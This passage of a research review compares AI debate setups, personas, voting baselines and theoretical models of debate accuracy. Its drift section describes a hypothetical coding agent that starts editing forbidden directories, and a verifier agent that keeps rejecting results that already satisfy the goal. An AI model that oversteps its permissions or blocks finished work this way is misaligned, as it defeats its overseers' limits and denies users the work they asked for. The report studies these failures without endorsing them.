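# Debates between two AI personas: effects on reasoning quality and goal drift

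## What is a debate between two AI personas, and what could it change?

In a two-persona debate, two AI agents exchange arguments over several rounds, each taking one turn per round. The agents have different characters, opposite positions to defend, or both. Some debates also have a judge, either a person or another model, who reads the arguments and decides. Since 2023, researchers have built such debates for arithmetic, medical questions, translation, fake-news detection and other tasks, mostly hoping that argument will expose mistakes a single model would leave uncorrected.

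### How two agents read each other

A large language model takes in text and continues it. An agent, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), acts, observes the result and adapts to that feedback. Engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a *harness*, which is ordinary computer code that assembles the model's input, processes its output, calls tools, keeps track of the current state and repeats the cycle. Most debaters are agents only in a limited sense because all they do is write the next turn, whereas an agent that edits files or buys shares can do damage between turns.

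A developer shapes an agent largely through its *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, described the version that the AI company Anthropic had just introduced as the text before the first user message, plus a promise that the model would follow it more closely than anything later. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise says it wants its models to follow a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, though this doesn't guarantee that they will.

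One sentence in the system prompt is enough to set up a character. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the example of a helpful coding assistant who specializes in Python. Debate studies can use more unusual characters. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) draws its debaters from a pool of 50 personas, including a Roman imperial jurist and an extreme minimalist architect, and inserts each description after the words "You are".

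The harness has to connect the two agents, because nothing inside the model does. Anthropic documents its interface as stateless by default, so every request must carry the whole conversation so far. Anthropic also notes that earlier turns need not have come from the model. A developer can therefore keep two transcripts of one debate, one for each debater. Each transcript presents the debater's own turns as its own and the opponent's turns as incoming messages, so a debater "reads" the other side's argument only in the sense that the argument is part of its input.

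The two debaters are often one model called twice. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found that 81.5% of the approaches ran all their agents on the same model and that 86.1% passed messages between agents word for word.

### One question, four setups

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) contains a question that illustrates the options. Circle A has one third the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it returns to its starting point. How many times does A revolve?

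The right answer is 4. If A has radius *r*, its centre travels around a circle of radius 4*r*, a distance of 8π*r*, and a rolling circle turns once for every 2π*r* that its centre moves. The tempting answer is 3, because B's circumference, 6π*r*, is three times A's, 2π*r*.

A model working alone does the division and answers 3. The developer can ask it to check its work, but the check starts from the same calculation. In the paper's illustration, the model confirms that it used the correct formula and keeps its answer of 3.

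Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had copies of a model without assigned personas answer independently, then pasted each copy's answer into the others' input and asked for an updated response. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so with two copies, one might answer 3 and the other 4 before either has read the other's answer.

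The same paper gives an example of one copy reading another's answer. The copies must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy reaches 225 by guessing, and the other correctly calculates 595. After reading that calculation, the first copy corrects its count of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round it agrees with 595 without giving any new arithmetic. The transcript doesn't show whether it checked the sum or deferred to the other copy.

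*Two characters without fixed sides.* The minimalist architect and the Roman jurist are given the circle question. The architect might reduce the problem to a single division and answer 3, while the jurist might ask what counts as a revolution and answer 4. Or both might answer 3. Their instructions let them give any answer, including the same one.

In one format, two debaters are assigned opposite sides and a judge picks between them. For example, one must argue that the answer is 3 and the other that it is 4, whatever the model would answer by default. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* helped establish a looser version, with an affirmative side and a negative side that is simply told to disagree.

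Four ingredients vary across these setups:

| Setup | Second answer | Persona | Opposition | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | no | no | no | no |
| Two copies without personas | yes | no | no | yes |
| Two characters, free to agree | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Two assigned sides and a judge | yes | optional | yes | yes |

Suppose the assigned-sides debate gets the circle question right and the lone model gets it wrong. The two setups differ in at least three ingredients, and the debate also adds a judge, so we can't tell which of these helped; a second attempt alone might have been enough.

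Each ingredient has its own control. The control for the second answer is to ask one model the same question several times independently and take the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency, but *sample and vote* is a plainer name. Two debaters write six answers over three rounds, so it is fair to compare them with six independent samples rather than one. A comparison has a *matched budget* when both sides use the same number of answers or tokens.

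To isolate the effect of the persona, researchers can run the same setup without the character description. For opposition, Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran two copies of the same model as supporter and opposer of a statement, and also as neutral discussants. The effect of the exchange is the hardest to isolate, because a model may change its answer just from being asked again. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, replaced a peer's argument with filler text of the same length and left the rest of the input unchanged.

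### Backgrounds, personalities and stances

This literature uses "persona" for several things. Motger and colleagues define it as the characteristics that shape how an agent reasons and argues, other than its function in the debate. They sort these characteristics into background, personality and stance.

A background sets who the agent is and what it presumably knows. One phishing detector in the survey has separate inspectors for a page's code, address, content and brand. A personality affects how the agent argues. The agent may be stubborn or suggestible, easy-going or overconfident, mildly or severely critical. A stance sets the position the agent defends. For example, a prosecutor argues that a news item is fake and a defender argues that it is genuine. The position can also be an answer to a question, with one debater arguing for the correct option and the other for the strongest wrong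 one. In at least one system, the prosecutor and defender swap sides between rounds.

A debater's stance can be set independently of its character, although the survey treats stance as part of persona. The Roman jurist could defend either 3 or 4, and so could a debater with no character at all. *Persona* is the better word for the character, profession or traits, and *assigned side* for the position. Motger and colleagues consider stance a more mature control than personality traits, because experimenters define traits less consistently and have more trouble isolating their effects. They also warn that a fixed stance can impose conflict on a task that doesn't call for any.

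Personas also differ from roles. A role is a function in the debate, such as debater, judge, summarizer or moderator. Of the 151 approaches that Motger and colleagues extracted from 141 studies, 38.4% had a judge, so most reached a result without one.

In 53.6% of the approaches, at least two participants had different personas, and in 44.4% all participants shared one. In a separate count, 53.6% specified no persona beyond the task instructions, 28.5% used personas that the designers wrote in advance, and 17.9% generated them automatically to suit the task. A paper about "multi-agent debate" may well involve no characters at all. The shares for "different personas" and "no persona specified" add up to more than 100%, so the categories overlap, possibly because an approach that compares several designs counts more than once.

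### Two purposes

Qian distinguishes two purposes for debate. In debate for answer generation, the models exchange and revise responses to improve their joint answer. In debate for oversight, first proposed as a way to supervise AI systems, a judge uses the competing arguments to assess answers that the judge might be unable to produce or verify alone.

A debate can serve one purpose without serving the other. If both debaters settle on 4 after one round, the user gets a correct answer, but a judge who wanted to hear the best case for each side has little to compare. If neither debater changes its answer, one of them is still wrong, but the judge may have learned exactly where they disagree. So how often debaters change their minds can't be used to measure a debate's quality without knowing what the debate was for.

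### Four kinds of drift

Long exchanges can go off course in several ways, and "drift" has become the word for all of them.

*Problem drift* concerns the discussion as a whole. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a systematic decay in performance as agents gradually diverge from the initial task. In the paper's example, an agent playing an English instructor introduces a logical error, the other agents agree without questioning it, and the group reaches the wrong solution. The paper measures drift by answer quality, so a discussion that wanders while its answers stay as good in every round has not drifted. If the answers get worse and later return to their earlier quality, the discussion has drifted and recovered.

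*Stance drift* is a debater's movement away from its assigned side. The debater with instructions to defend 3 writes, in its third turn, that the answer is really 4. (The paper *Stance Drift* (2026) uses the term differently, for a model that fails to preserve the position in a message it is supposed to convey.)

*Persona drift* is a model's gradual loss of its assigned character. For example, the Roman jurist cites precedent in the first round but writes like a generic chatbot by the eighth. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this as progressive divergence from the assigned role and relays the hypothesis that the conversation outweighs the system prompt as it grows. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) offers a similar account, in which the model favours recent text over distant instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead uses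 the term for a model's movement away from its default character, the helpful assistant.

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions, as defined in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). It shows up in the agent's actions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a coding agent with permission to modify only certain files respects that limit at first, then gradually starts editing files in forbidden directories.

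These kinds of drift can occur separately. The jurist may concede the argument while still writing like a jurist, which is stance drift without persona drift. Two debaters may also keep their positions and personas throughout while the argument shifts from rolling circles to the wording of the question.

Stance drift also differs from the others because it can be desirable. For example, the debater assigned to 3 concedes after finding no flaw in the argument about the path of A's centre. It has failed at its role by leaving its side, but it has reasoned well, because the argument was sound and its answer went from wrong to right. If it had started at 4 and given way to a confident case for 3, a chart of positions would show the same loss of its side. It therefore helps to record the direction of each *flip* (a change of answer between rounds). Opinion questions have no answer key, and Qian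 points out that on these questions staying consistent is not necessarily correct and changing position is not necessarily an error.

A debater's words can also fail to match its position. It may write "I disagree" and keep the same answer, or write a polite acknowledgement and switch answers. Qian therefore separately measures the agreement a model reports, the agreement its text expresses, and the answer it gives.

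### Why conflict might help, and why it might hurt

Debate is meant to make up for a model's weakness at checking its own answers. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* describes a problem it calls Degeneration-of-Thought, in which a model that is confident in an answer can't generate new thoughts by reflecting further, even if the answer is wrong. In a debate, each agent corrects the other's distorted thinking, challenges its rigidity, and gives it feedback that it did not write itself.

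Opposition also divides the work between the debaters. One argues for an answer, and the other only has to find the false or missing step that any wrong argument must contain. A debater that has to deny the answer 3 can't just repeat the division, so it has to look for what the division leaves out, which is the trip around B. Even if the first debater never concedes, the objection is in the transcript for a judge to use. Similarly, a second agent whose job is to object might notice that the discussion has drifted from the question, or that an acting agent has drifted from its goal, before the first agent's own text has made the drift look normal.

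Debaters can pass on errors as well as corrections, because one model call's output becomes the input of the next, as Ko and Geiping describe for agents in general. After ten turns of 300 words each, a twenty-word persona is followed by 3,000 words of argument, half of them the opponent's. If recent text outweighs distant instructions, the opponent gradually becomes a larger influence than the persona. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may also share the blind spot that produced an error, so their agreement would look like independent confirmation when it isn't.

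For agents that take actions, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent that keeps to its goal under direct pressure can still pick up drift from another agent's text in its context. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another danger, that an agent given a role may put the role's objective above the overall task. For example, a verifier meant to accept only answers beyond doubt may keep rejecting results that already satisfy the goal.

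Instructing the second debater to oppose the first carries the same risk, because the instruction applies even when the first answer is right. If the first debater correctly answers 4, the second still has to argue against it, and a persuasive case for 3 is very easy to write.

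## Does arguing from opposite sides beat asking a model several times?

The best-known protocol for making two models argue from opposite sides comes from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). In that paper's own tests, debate beat both a single answer and a vote over several answers. But in later comparisons, a vote has often done as well as a debate while using fewer tokens, and in one 2026 evaluation the opposing-sides version did worse than the same model answering alone.

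### Two sides and a judge

The debaters and the judge are all calls to a language model. Both debaters receive the question and the rules, including a reminder that they needn't fully agree because the aim is to find the correct answer. The debate then runs as follows:

1. The affirmative debater gives its view. Nobody assigns it an answer, so it gives whatever the model would say by default.
2. The negative debater reads that view together with the instruction "You disagree with the affirmative side's points", and gives its own reasons and answer.
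3. The judge reads the round and decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If it has, the debate stops.
4. If it hasn't, the debaters go another round, and each of them now reads everything that came before.
5. When the rounds run out, the judge extracts a final answer from the whole transcript.

The limit is five rounds, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025).

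In the circle question from the previous section, the negative debater argues that circle A turns three times about its own centre and once more by travelling around B, and the judge decides the answer is 4. The paper's illustration shows the affirmative side as a devil and the negative side as an angel who corrects the devil's mistakes. The design therefore assumes that the first answer is probably wrong, which is reasonable for trick questions.

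The protocol was meant to prevent Degeneration-of-Thought, in which a confident model gets nothing new from reflection. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers had models either debate or reflect for five rounds, and marked by hand whether each step disagreed with the one before. Reflection produced little disagreement. In a translation test, they also scored how much the second translation differed from the first, and debate scored 49.7 against 19.3 for reflection. That difference proves little, since a debater told to disagree has to write something different. The error rates are more informative: 24.8% of translations got an ambiguous phrase wrong with debate, compared with 29.0% with reflection.

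### Results in 2023 and 2026

The paper's main reasoning test had 200 arithmetic questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26.0% of them right alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with voting among several sampled answers, and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 alone got 51.0%. Debate beat voting by 7.5 points, but switching from GPT-3.5-Turbo alone to GPT-4 alone added 25 points.

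The translation test used Chinese sentences that go wrong if translated literally. One means "destroy a division of the enemy", but GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both translated it as "eat up an enemy division". The debate produced "eliminate an enemy division". For sentences with ambiguous words, professional translators rated GPT-3.5-Turbo at 3.14 out of 5 alone and 3.78 with debate, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4. For the other two kinds of ambiguity in the test, debate beat GPT-4 by only 0.04 and 0.02 points.

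The voting baseline in the arithmetic test may have been weak. The paper describes it only as sampling "multiple responses", and lists temperature 0 as its general setting, at which a model writes nearly the same text every time. If the baseline also used that setting, the vote was between nearly identical responses.

In the same month, Du and colleagues reported gains from their debate without opposition, mostly using three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds. On sums with six two-digit numbers, one copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0%, and the debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, and the error margins for voting and debate overlapped. With three copies, a vote needs three answers and two rounds of debate need at least six, so the debate also used more computation.

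In some of the debates Du and colleagues ran, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote on the starting answers couldn't have done. They also found that the copies agreed with each other rather easily, and that prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. That gives some support to building in disagreement.

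In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of debate on one 7-billion-parameter Pangu model. They called the version with an affirmative side, a negative side and a judge "adversarial debate", and the version without assigned sides "interactive debate". They also tested a short self-revision procedure, in which the model criticizes its first solution and then rewrites it. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model got right with each method.

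| Test | One answer | Opposing sides and judge | Debate without sides | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic with awkward numbers) | 61.7 | 48.4 | 62.1 | 67.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 90.3 | 91.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.2 | 78.7 | 85.4 | 89.0 |

Opposing-sides debate scored 13.3, 4.4 and 5.5 points lower than a single answer on the three tests. On ARC-Challenge it also used the most tokens on average, and some debates ran to about 70,000 tokens. Debate without sides scored slightly higher than a single answer on all three tests, so the losses seem to come from arguing opposite sides rather than from debating itself. The comparison is imperfect because debate without sides ends with a count of the answers instead of a judge's decision.

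One likely reason the protocol helped in 2023 and hurt in 2026 is how often the first answer was wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed about three quarters of the trick questions, so an opponent told to disagree was usually right. The Pangu model got 87% of the ARC-Challenge questions right unaided, so an opponent there mostly attacks correct answers. A second possible reason is the stopping rule, since more rounds give the opponent more chances to talk the others out of a good answer. The 2023 paper found that its protocol needed a judge who could end the debate early, whereas Li and colleagues describe a judge who decides after reading the complete transcript.

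These figures are for the Pangu model with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. Turning that mode on raised the single-answer scores to 65.9%, 90.0% and 95.7%. With the mode on, debate without assigned sides added another 1.5 points on ARC-Challenge, while self-revision lowered the HumanEval score by 4.3 points. Most current models already reason at length before answering, which leaves less for another agent to fix.

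### Why several answers help on their own

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The majority answer from three attempts is correct if all three are correct, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 64.8%. With nine attempts, the majority is correct 73.3% of the time, even though each attempt is still correct only 60% of the time.

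Majority voting only works when the model's most likely answer is the right one. If a model gives the right answer to the circle question, 4, 20% of the time and answers 3 the rest of the time, a majority of nine answers is right just 2% of the time. Voting does badly on trick questions for this reason, so debate has the most room to do better on them.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without reaching 50%, because the wrong answers split the remaining votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a lower bound for this case. Let *K* be the number of possible answers, *N* the number of voters, and Δ the gap in probability between the right answer and the most popular wrong one. If *N* > *K*/Δ², then

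P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²).

The bound approaches 1 as *N* grows, for any positive gap, but it is very loose for small groups. In the yes-or-no example, Δ is 0.2 and the formula applies only above 50 voters, although the direct calculation already shows a gain with three. There is a sharper result for small groups in an appendix.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time. If a model with 60% accuracy always gets the same 60 questions out of 100 right and fails the other 40, asking it nine times changes nothing. Voting helps on questions where its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

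Asking a model twice and settling disagreements with a coin toss is no more accurate than asking once. If two independent attempts are each right 60% of the time, both are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and exactly one is right the remaining 48%. The coin toss picks the right answer in half of those split cases, so the accuracy is 36% + 24% = 60%. A two-persona debate therefore needs another way to settle disagreements, usually a judge, and much of its value depends on how well that judge does so.

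If the judge picks the right side of a disagreement with probability *q*, the debate's accuracy is 0.36 + 0.48*q*. Three rounds between two debaters and one verdict take seven model calls, and a vote over seven independent answers would be right 71.0% of the time. To match that, the judge must choose correctly in about 73% of disagreements, even though the model itself is right only 60% of the time. This assumes that the debaters' answers don't improve during the debate, so the judge's advantage has to come from reading their arguments.

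*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* describes a 2023 experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which a judge did better than a majority vote at settling debates that hadn't reached agreement after a fixed number of rounds. The review also warns that relying on a single judge concentrates the risk of bias, such as a preference for whichever side appears in a certain position. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* found that a judge also favours the debater that runs on the same model as itself.

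### The argument that debate is a fair game

Choi and colleagues go further and argue that exchanging answers adds nothing on average. In their model of debate, an agent's belief in the right answer is a *martingale*, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

Each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer, which works like a number of imaginary votes the agent has already seen. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities) with these weights, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. The overall chance of any answer is its share of the total weight.

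After each round, an agent reads its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. This is Bayesian updating with each answer counted as one piece of evidence, so a carefully argued answer adds no more weight than a careless guess.

The theorem needs one more condition, which is symmetry. When the agent updates, its belief in the right answer must equal the average belief among its neighbours. Copies of one model meet this condition if they start with the same beliefs and all read one another. Write *p*ₜ for an agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*. The theorem then states that

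E[*p*ₜ | beliefs after round *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁.

In words, whatever the agents believe now, another round leaves the expected belief in the right answer where it was.

The proof is short. Let *A* be the agent's total weight and *n* the number of neighbours. The right answer has weight *Ap*, where *p* is its share. The expected number of neighbours who give the right answer is *np*, because their average belief is also *p*. The right answer's new expected share is (*Ap* + *np*)/(*A* + *n*), which equals *p*.

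For example, if two debaters each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, each is right with probability 60%. Each then reads both answers. If both are right (probability 0.36), each debater's belief in the right answer rises to 5/7, or 71%. If they disagree (0.48), it falls to 4/7, or 57%. If both are wrong (0.16), it falls to 3/7, or 43%. A single debate can therefore help or hurt, but the probability-weighted average is still exactly 60%.

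In this model, debate can even make a majority vote less accurate, because it makes the agents' answers less independent. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If debate always brought the five to a unanimous answer, their expected accuracy would still be 60%, and voting wouldn't raise it. It would then be better to vote before the debate.

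Choi and colleagues tested this with two small open models on seven sets of questions. In one arrangement every agent reads all the others, in a "sparse" one each agent reads only some, and in a "centralized" one a single agent combines the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions that groups of five agents answered correctly.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven tests | Llama-3.1-8B, all seven tests |
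|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 81.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 76.0 | 80.5 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 67.0 | 80.5 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse, 2 rounds | 84.0 | 80.5 | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Centralized, 2 rounds | 43.0 | 81.6 | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Vote without debate | 99.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting has the best average for both models, though it uses only five answers and a two-round debate uses fifteen. Much of its lead on Qwen comes from the arithmetic test, where the debates did badly. Over the other six tests, voting and the two-round debate in which everyone reads everyone both average about 73% on Qwen. On Llama, voting stays ahead by more than two points even without arithmetic. The table therefore supports the claim that debate rarely adds much to a vote.

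The results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 94.3% with voting and 94.0% with a two-round debate, compared with 75.7% for a single answer. The average accuracy of individual agents before any vote barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

A martingale doesn't rise or fall on average, so anything that protects right answers more than wrong ones should raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested this by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds on Qwen, average accuracy rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the vote. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. They also tested two practical substitutes, freezing agents that agreed with the current majority and having each agent adopt the majority answer with 30% probability. Both beat ordinary debate on average,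 but neither beat the simple vote taken before any debate.

None of these debates had assigned sides, and the theorem doesn't cover debates that do, because a debater told to disagree isn't adding up its neighbours' answers. The martingale is therefore a useful baseline for the affirmative-negative protocol, but it doesn't prove that the protocol can't work. A judge who can tell a good argument from a bad one would break the model's assumptions in a way that favours the protocol.

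### The rival theorem

A 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) restate it alongside the martingale result and compare the assumptions in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*.

Here each answer comes from an underlying *concept*, written θ, which is roughly a way of understanding the problem. In the circle question, one concept is that only B's circumference matters, and another is that the path of A's centre matters. The model assumes that an agent's next response depends only on the concept behind it, and not separately on the question or the earlier discussion. When an agent reads the responses *z*₁ to *z*ₙ to a question *x*, its belief in a concept becomes

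P(θ | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(*x* | θ) × P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ).

Debate can help because the last terms weight each response by how much better it fits one concept than another. Suppose, for illustration, that a clear argument about the path of A's centre is nine times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one, while the division that gives 3 is only twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. An agent that reads one argument of each kind should multiply its odds in favour of the right concept by 9/2, or 4.5. In the vote-counting model, the two answers would cancel.

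The crucial assumption, called a *correct seed*, is that at least one agent's initial response fits the true concept better than it fits any other. Under this assumption, if a round includes a response that is strongly consistent with the true concept, expected accuracy in the next round is strictly higher than it would be without one. Under some further mild conditions, the debate's outcome is also more likely to be right than a majority vote over the initial answers.

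The first result is consistent with the martingale. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, the agents also end up with a higher belief after reading right answers than after reading wrong ones, but the average belief doesn't change. The second result does conflict with the martingale, which Yoa and colleagues attribute to the correct seed in one case and symmetry in the other. Under symmetry, a right answer influences the agents no more than a wrong one. A correct seed adds something to the discussion that favours the truth, and the agents respond to it in proportion to its strength.

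Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the models and the question. When one debater produces the right answer, it helps only if the others choose it over the alternatives, and small models often don't. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten debating copies of Ministral-3-8B produced the correct answer at least once on 53.0% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, but the group's final answer was correct on only 20.7%.

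Yoa and colleagues conclude that a system should debate only when debate is likely to help. A leading agent first answers alone, and the system measures its confidence by how much probability the model gave to the words of its answer. If confidence is high, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, a second agent challenges it, and others join only if the leader's confidence is still low. In the paper, this used about 1.3 times as much compute as a single agent on average. The accuracy guarantee assumes that a helpful peer appears reasonably often when the leader's confidence is low, and that the leader does no worse when one doesn't.

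### Debate and voting at equal cost

We can't tell from the theories how often real debates meet either set of assumptions, so it helps to compare methods with the same budget. Three recent studies come close to this for debates without personas.

*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reports the result most favourable to debate. Models had to infer unstated attributes, such as the neckline of a shirt or the material of a bracelet, from the pictures and titles of 1,610 products. Two copies of GPT-4o, neither with an assigned side, answered separately and then reconsidered after reading each other's reasoning. The control was a vote over ten independent answers, the same number that two agents give over five rounds. A single answer was right 85.68% of the time, the vote 86.69%, and the debate 87.91%.

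The debate's lead over voting is probably between 0.1 and 0.5 points, not 1.2. Its 87.91% score comes from taking the best round separately for each of the five product categories, an advantage the vote didn't have. In the paper's breakdown by number of rounds, two agents score 86.83% over five rounds, which gives the lead of 0.1. That score may be a slip, since the category scores in the same row average 87.2% when weighted by size, which would make the lead 0.5.

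A shorter debate did better in the same study. Two agents with two rounds scored 87.42% using four calls, fewer than half as many as the vote. Five agents with two rounds used ten calls, the same as the vote, and scored slightly worse, at 86.15%. So a brief exchange between two agents may be worthwhile in this study, but longer debates and larger groups weren't. Even with the same number of calls, a debate uses more tokens than the vote because each debater also has to read the others' reasoning. For GPT-4o, the second round roughly doubled the waiting time.

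Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to isolate the effect of reading other agents' arguments. They tested three small models, running each in groups of ten copies for three rounds, on hard arithmetic and on university-level science, logic and accounting. In the debate condition, each copy read its nine peers' answers with shortened explanations and then revised its own. In the self-correction condition, each copy got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy read its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

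| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| University subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| University subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
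| University subjects, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate isn't the best method in any row. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic more than doubled with debate compared with a single answer, but it improved just as much when copies revised their answers without hearing from anyone, so the improvement came from revising and voting. Ministral did worse on arithmetic after a debate than with a single answer, because its copies kept abandoning correct answers after reading their peers' responses. For Llama, the differences between debate and self-correction are too small to be statistically reliable.

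The success of unrelated reasoning is odd, and the paper interprets it cautiously. The text was coherent working from other problems, so a copy might have picked up a useful calculation method or answer format from it. Still, relevant arguments from peers helped Qwen less than irrelevant ones did. Shortening the explanations may have hurt the debate, since each copy saw at most about 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, which may be too few for a good argument.

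The comparison is worse for debate once token use is counted. For Qwen on arithmetic, debate used 18,240 tokens per problem and self-correction used 5,396. Across all models and tests, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, almost entirely because the debaters had to read so much. With the same number of tokens, self-correction could run longer or with more copies. The debating groups were also much larger than two personas and had no assigned sides, so the results are better evidence about unstructured exchange than about opposition.

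*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) is the closest test of a two-agent format. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question. A single answer could use all 960, and each of three votes could use 320. In the debate, two agents each wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a closing statement, then a moderator gave the verdict, and these seven turns shared the 960 tokens. The questions came from MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

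| Test and model | One answer | Vote of three | Two-agent debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral-3-8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

No method wins everywhere. Debate won only with Llama on MuSiQue, where it used far more of its allowance than voting did, so the extra text may explain some of the difference. With the same model on GSM8K, debate lost to voting by 22.6 points, a much larger margin. Ministral's poor voting result on GSM8K probably comes from sampling with too much randomness for arithmetic, according to the paper.

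Debate had a small average advantage over the vote for Llama on MuSiQue, but the two methods often differed on individual questions. Of 300 questions, the debate corrected 47 that the vote had got wrong and got 37 wrong that the vote had got right. Choi and colleagues describe similar gains and losses that cancel out, although here the gains are slightly larger. Llama would get 56.0% right if it always used whichever method worked, so someone who could predict which questions needed a debate would do much better than with either method alone.

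Disagreement among the votes is an obvious signal for when to debate. On the 74 questions where all three of Llama's votes differed, voting was little more than a guess. It was right 16% of the time, while debate was right 35% of the time, correcting 16 answers and spoiling 2. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi therefore tried voting first and debating only after a three-way split. This beat the better of always voting and always debating by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, though neither gain is statistically reliable. The approach misses most of the errors that debate corrects, because 31 of Llama's 47 corrections came on questions where at least two of the three votes had agreed on a wrong answer.

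## Do the characters given to debaters improve their reasoning?

Personas made reasoning slightly worse in a large test from September 2026. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* compared debates with and without personas on 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), and the debates without personas gave more correct answers on average. Some evidence favours personas, but much of it is actually about how stubborn a debater is or who gets to speak when.

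### Fifty characters, 23 models

The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Each answered 100 arithmetic questions, 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, 100 academic questions from MMLU and 100 common-sense questions from CommonsenseQA. It also wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. The basic debate followed Du and colleagues' procedure, in which three copies of one model debate for three rounds. For the four tests with an answer key, a majority vote over the final answers decided the result.

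That makes nine answers per question, so the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The persona debates followed the same procedure, except that the system prompt gave each copy a character. Most of the 50 available characters are unrelated to the questions. Besides the jurist and the architect, they include a dread pirate captain, a Gothic novelist, and a Zen master who speaks only in riddles.

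The table gives average accuracy over the 23 models. For the biographies, it gives the percentage of checkable claims that a panel of three other models judged correct.

| Test | One answer | Vote of nine | Debate, no personas | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
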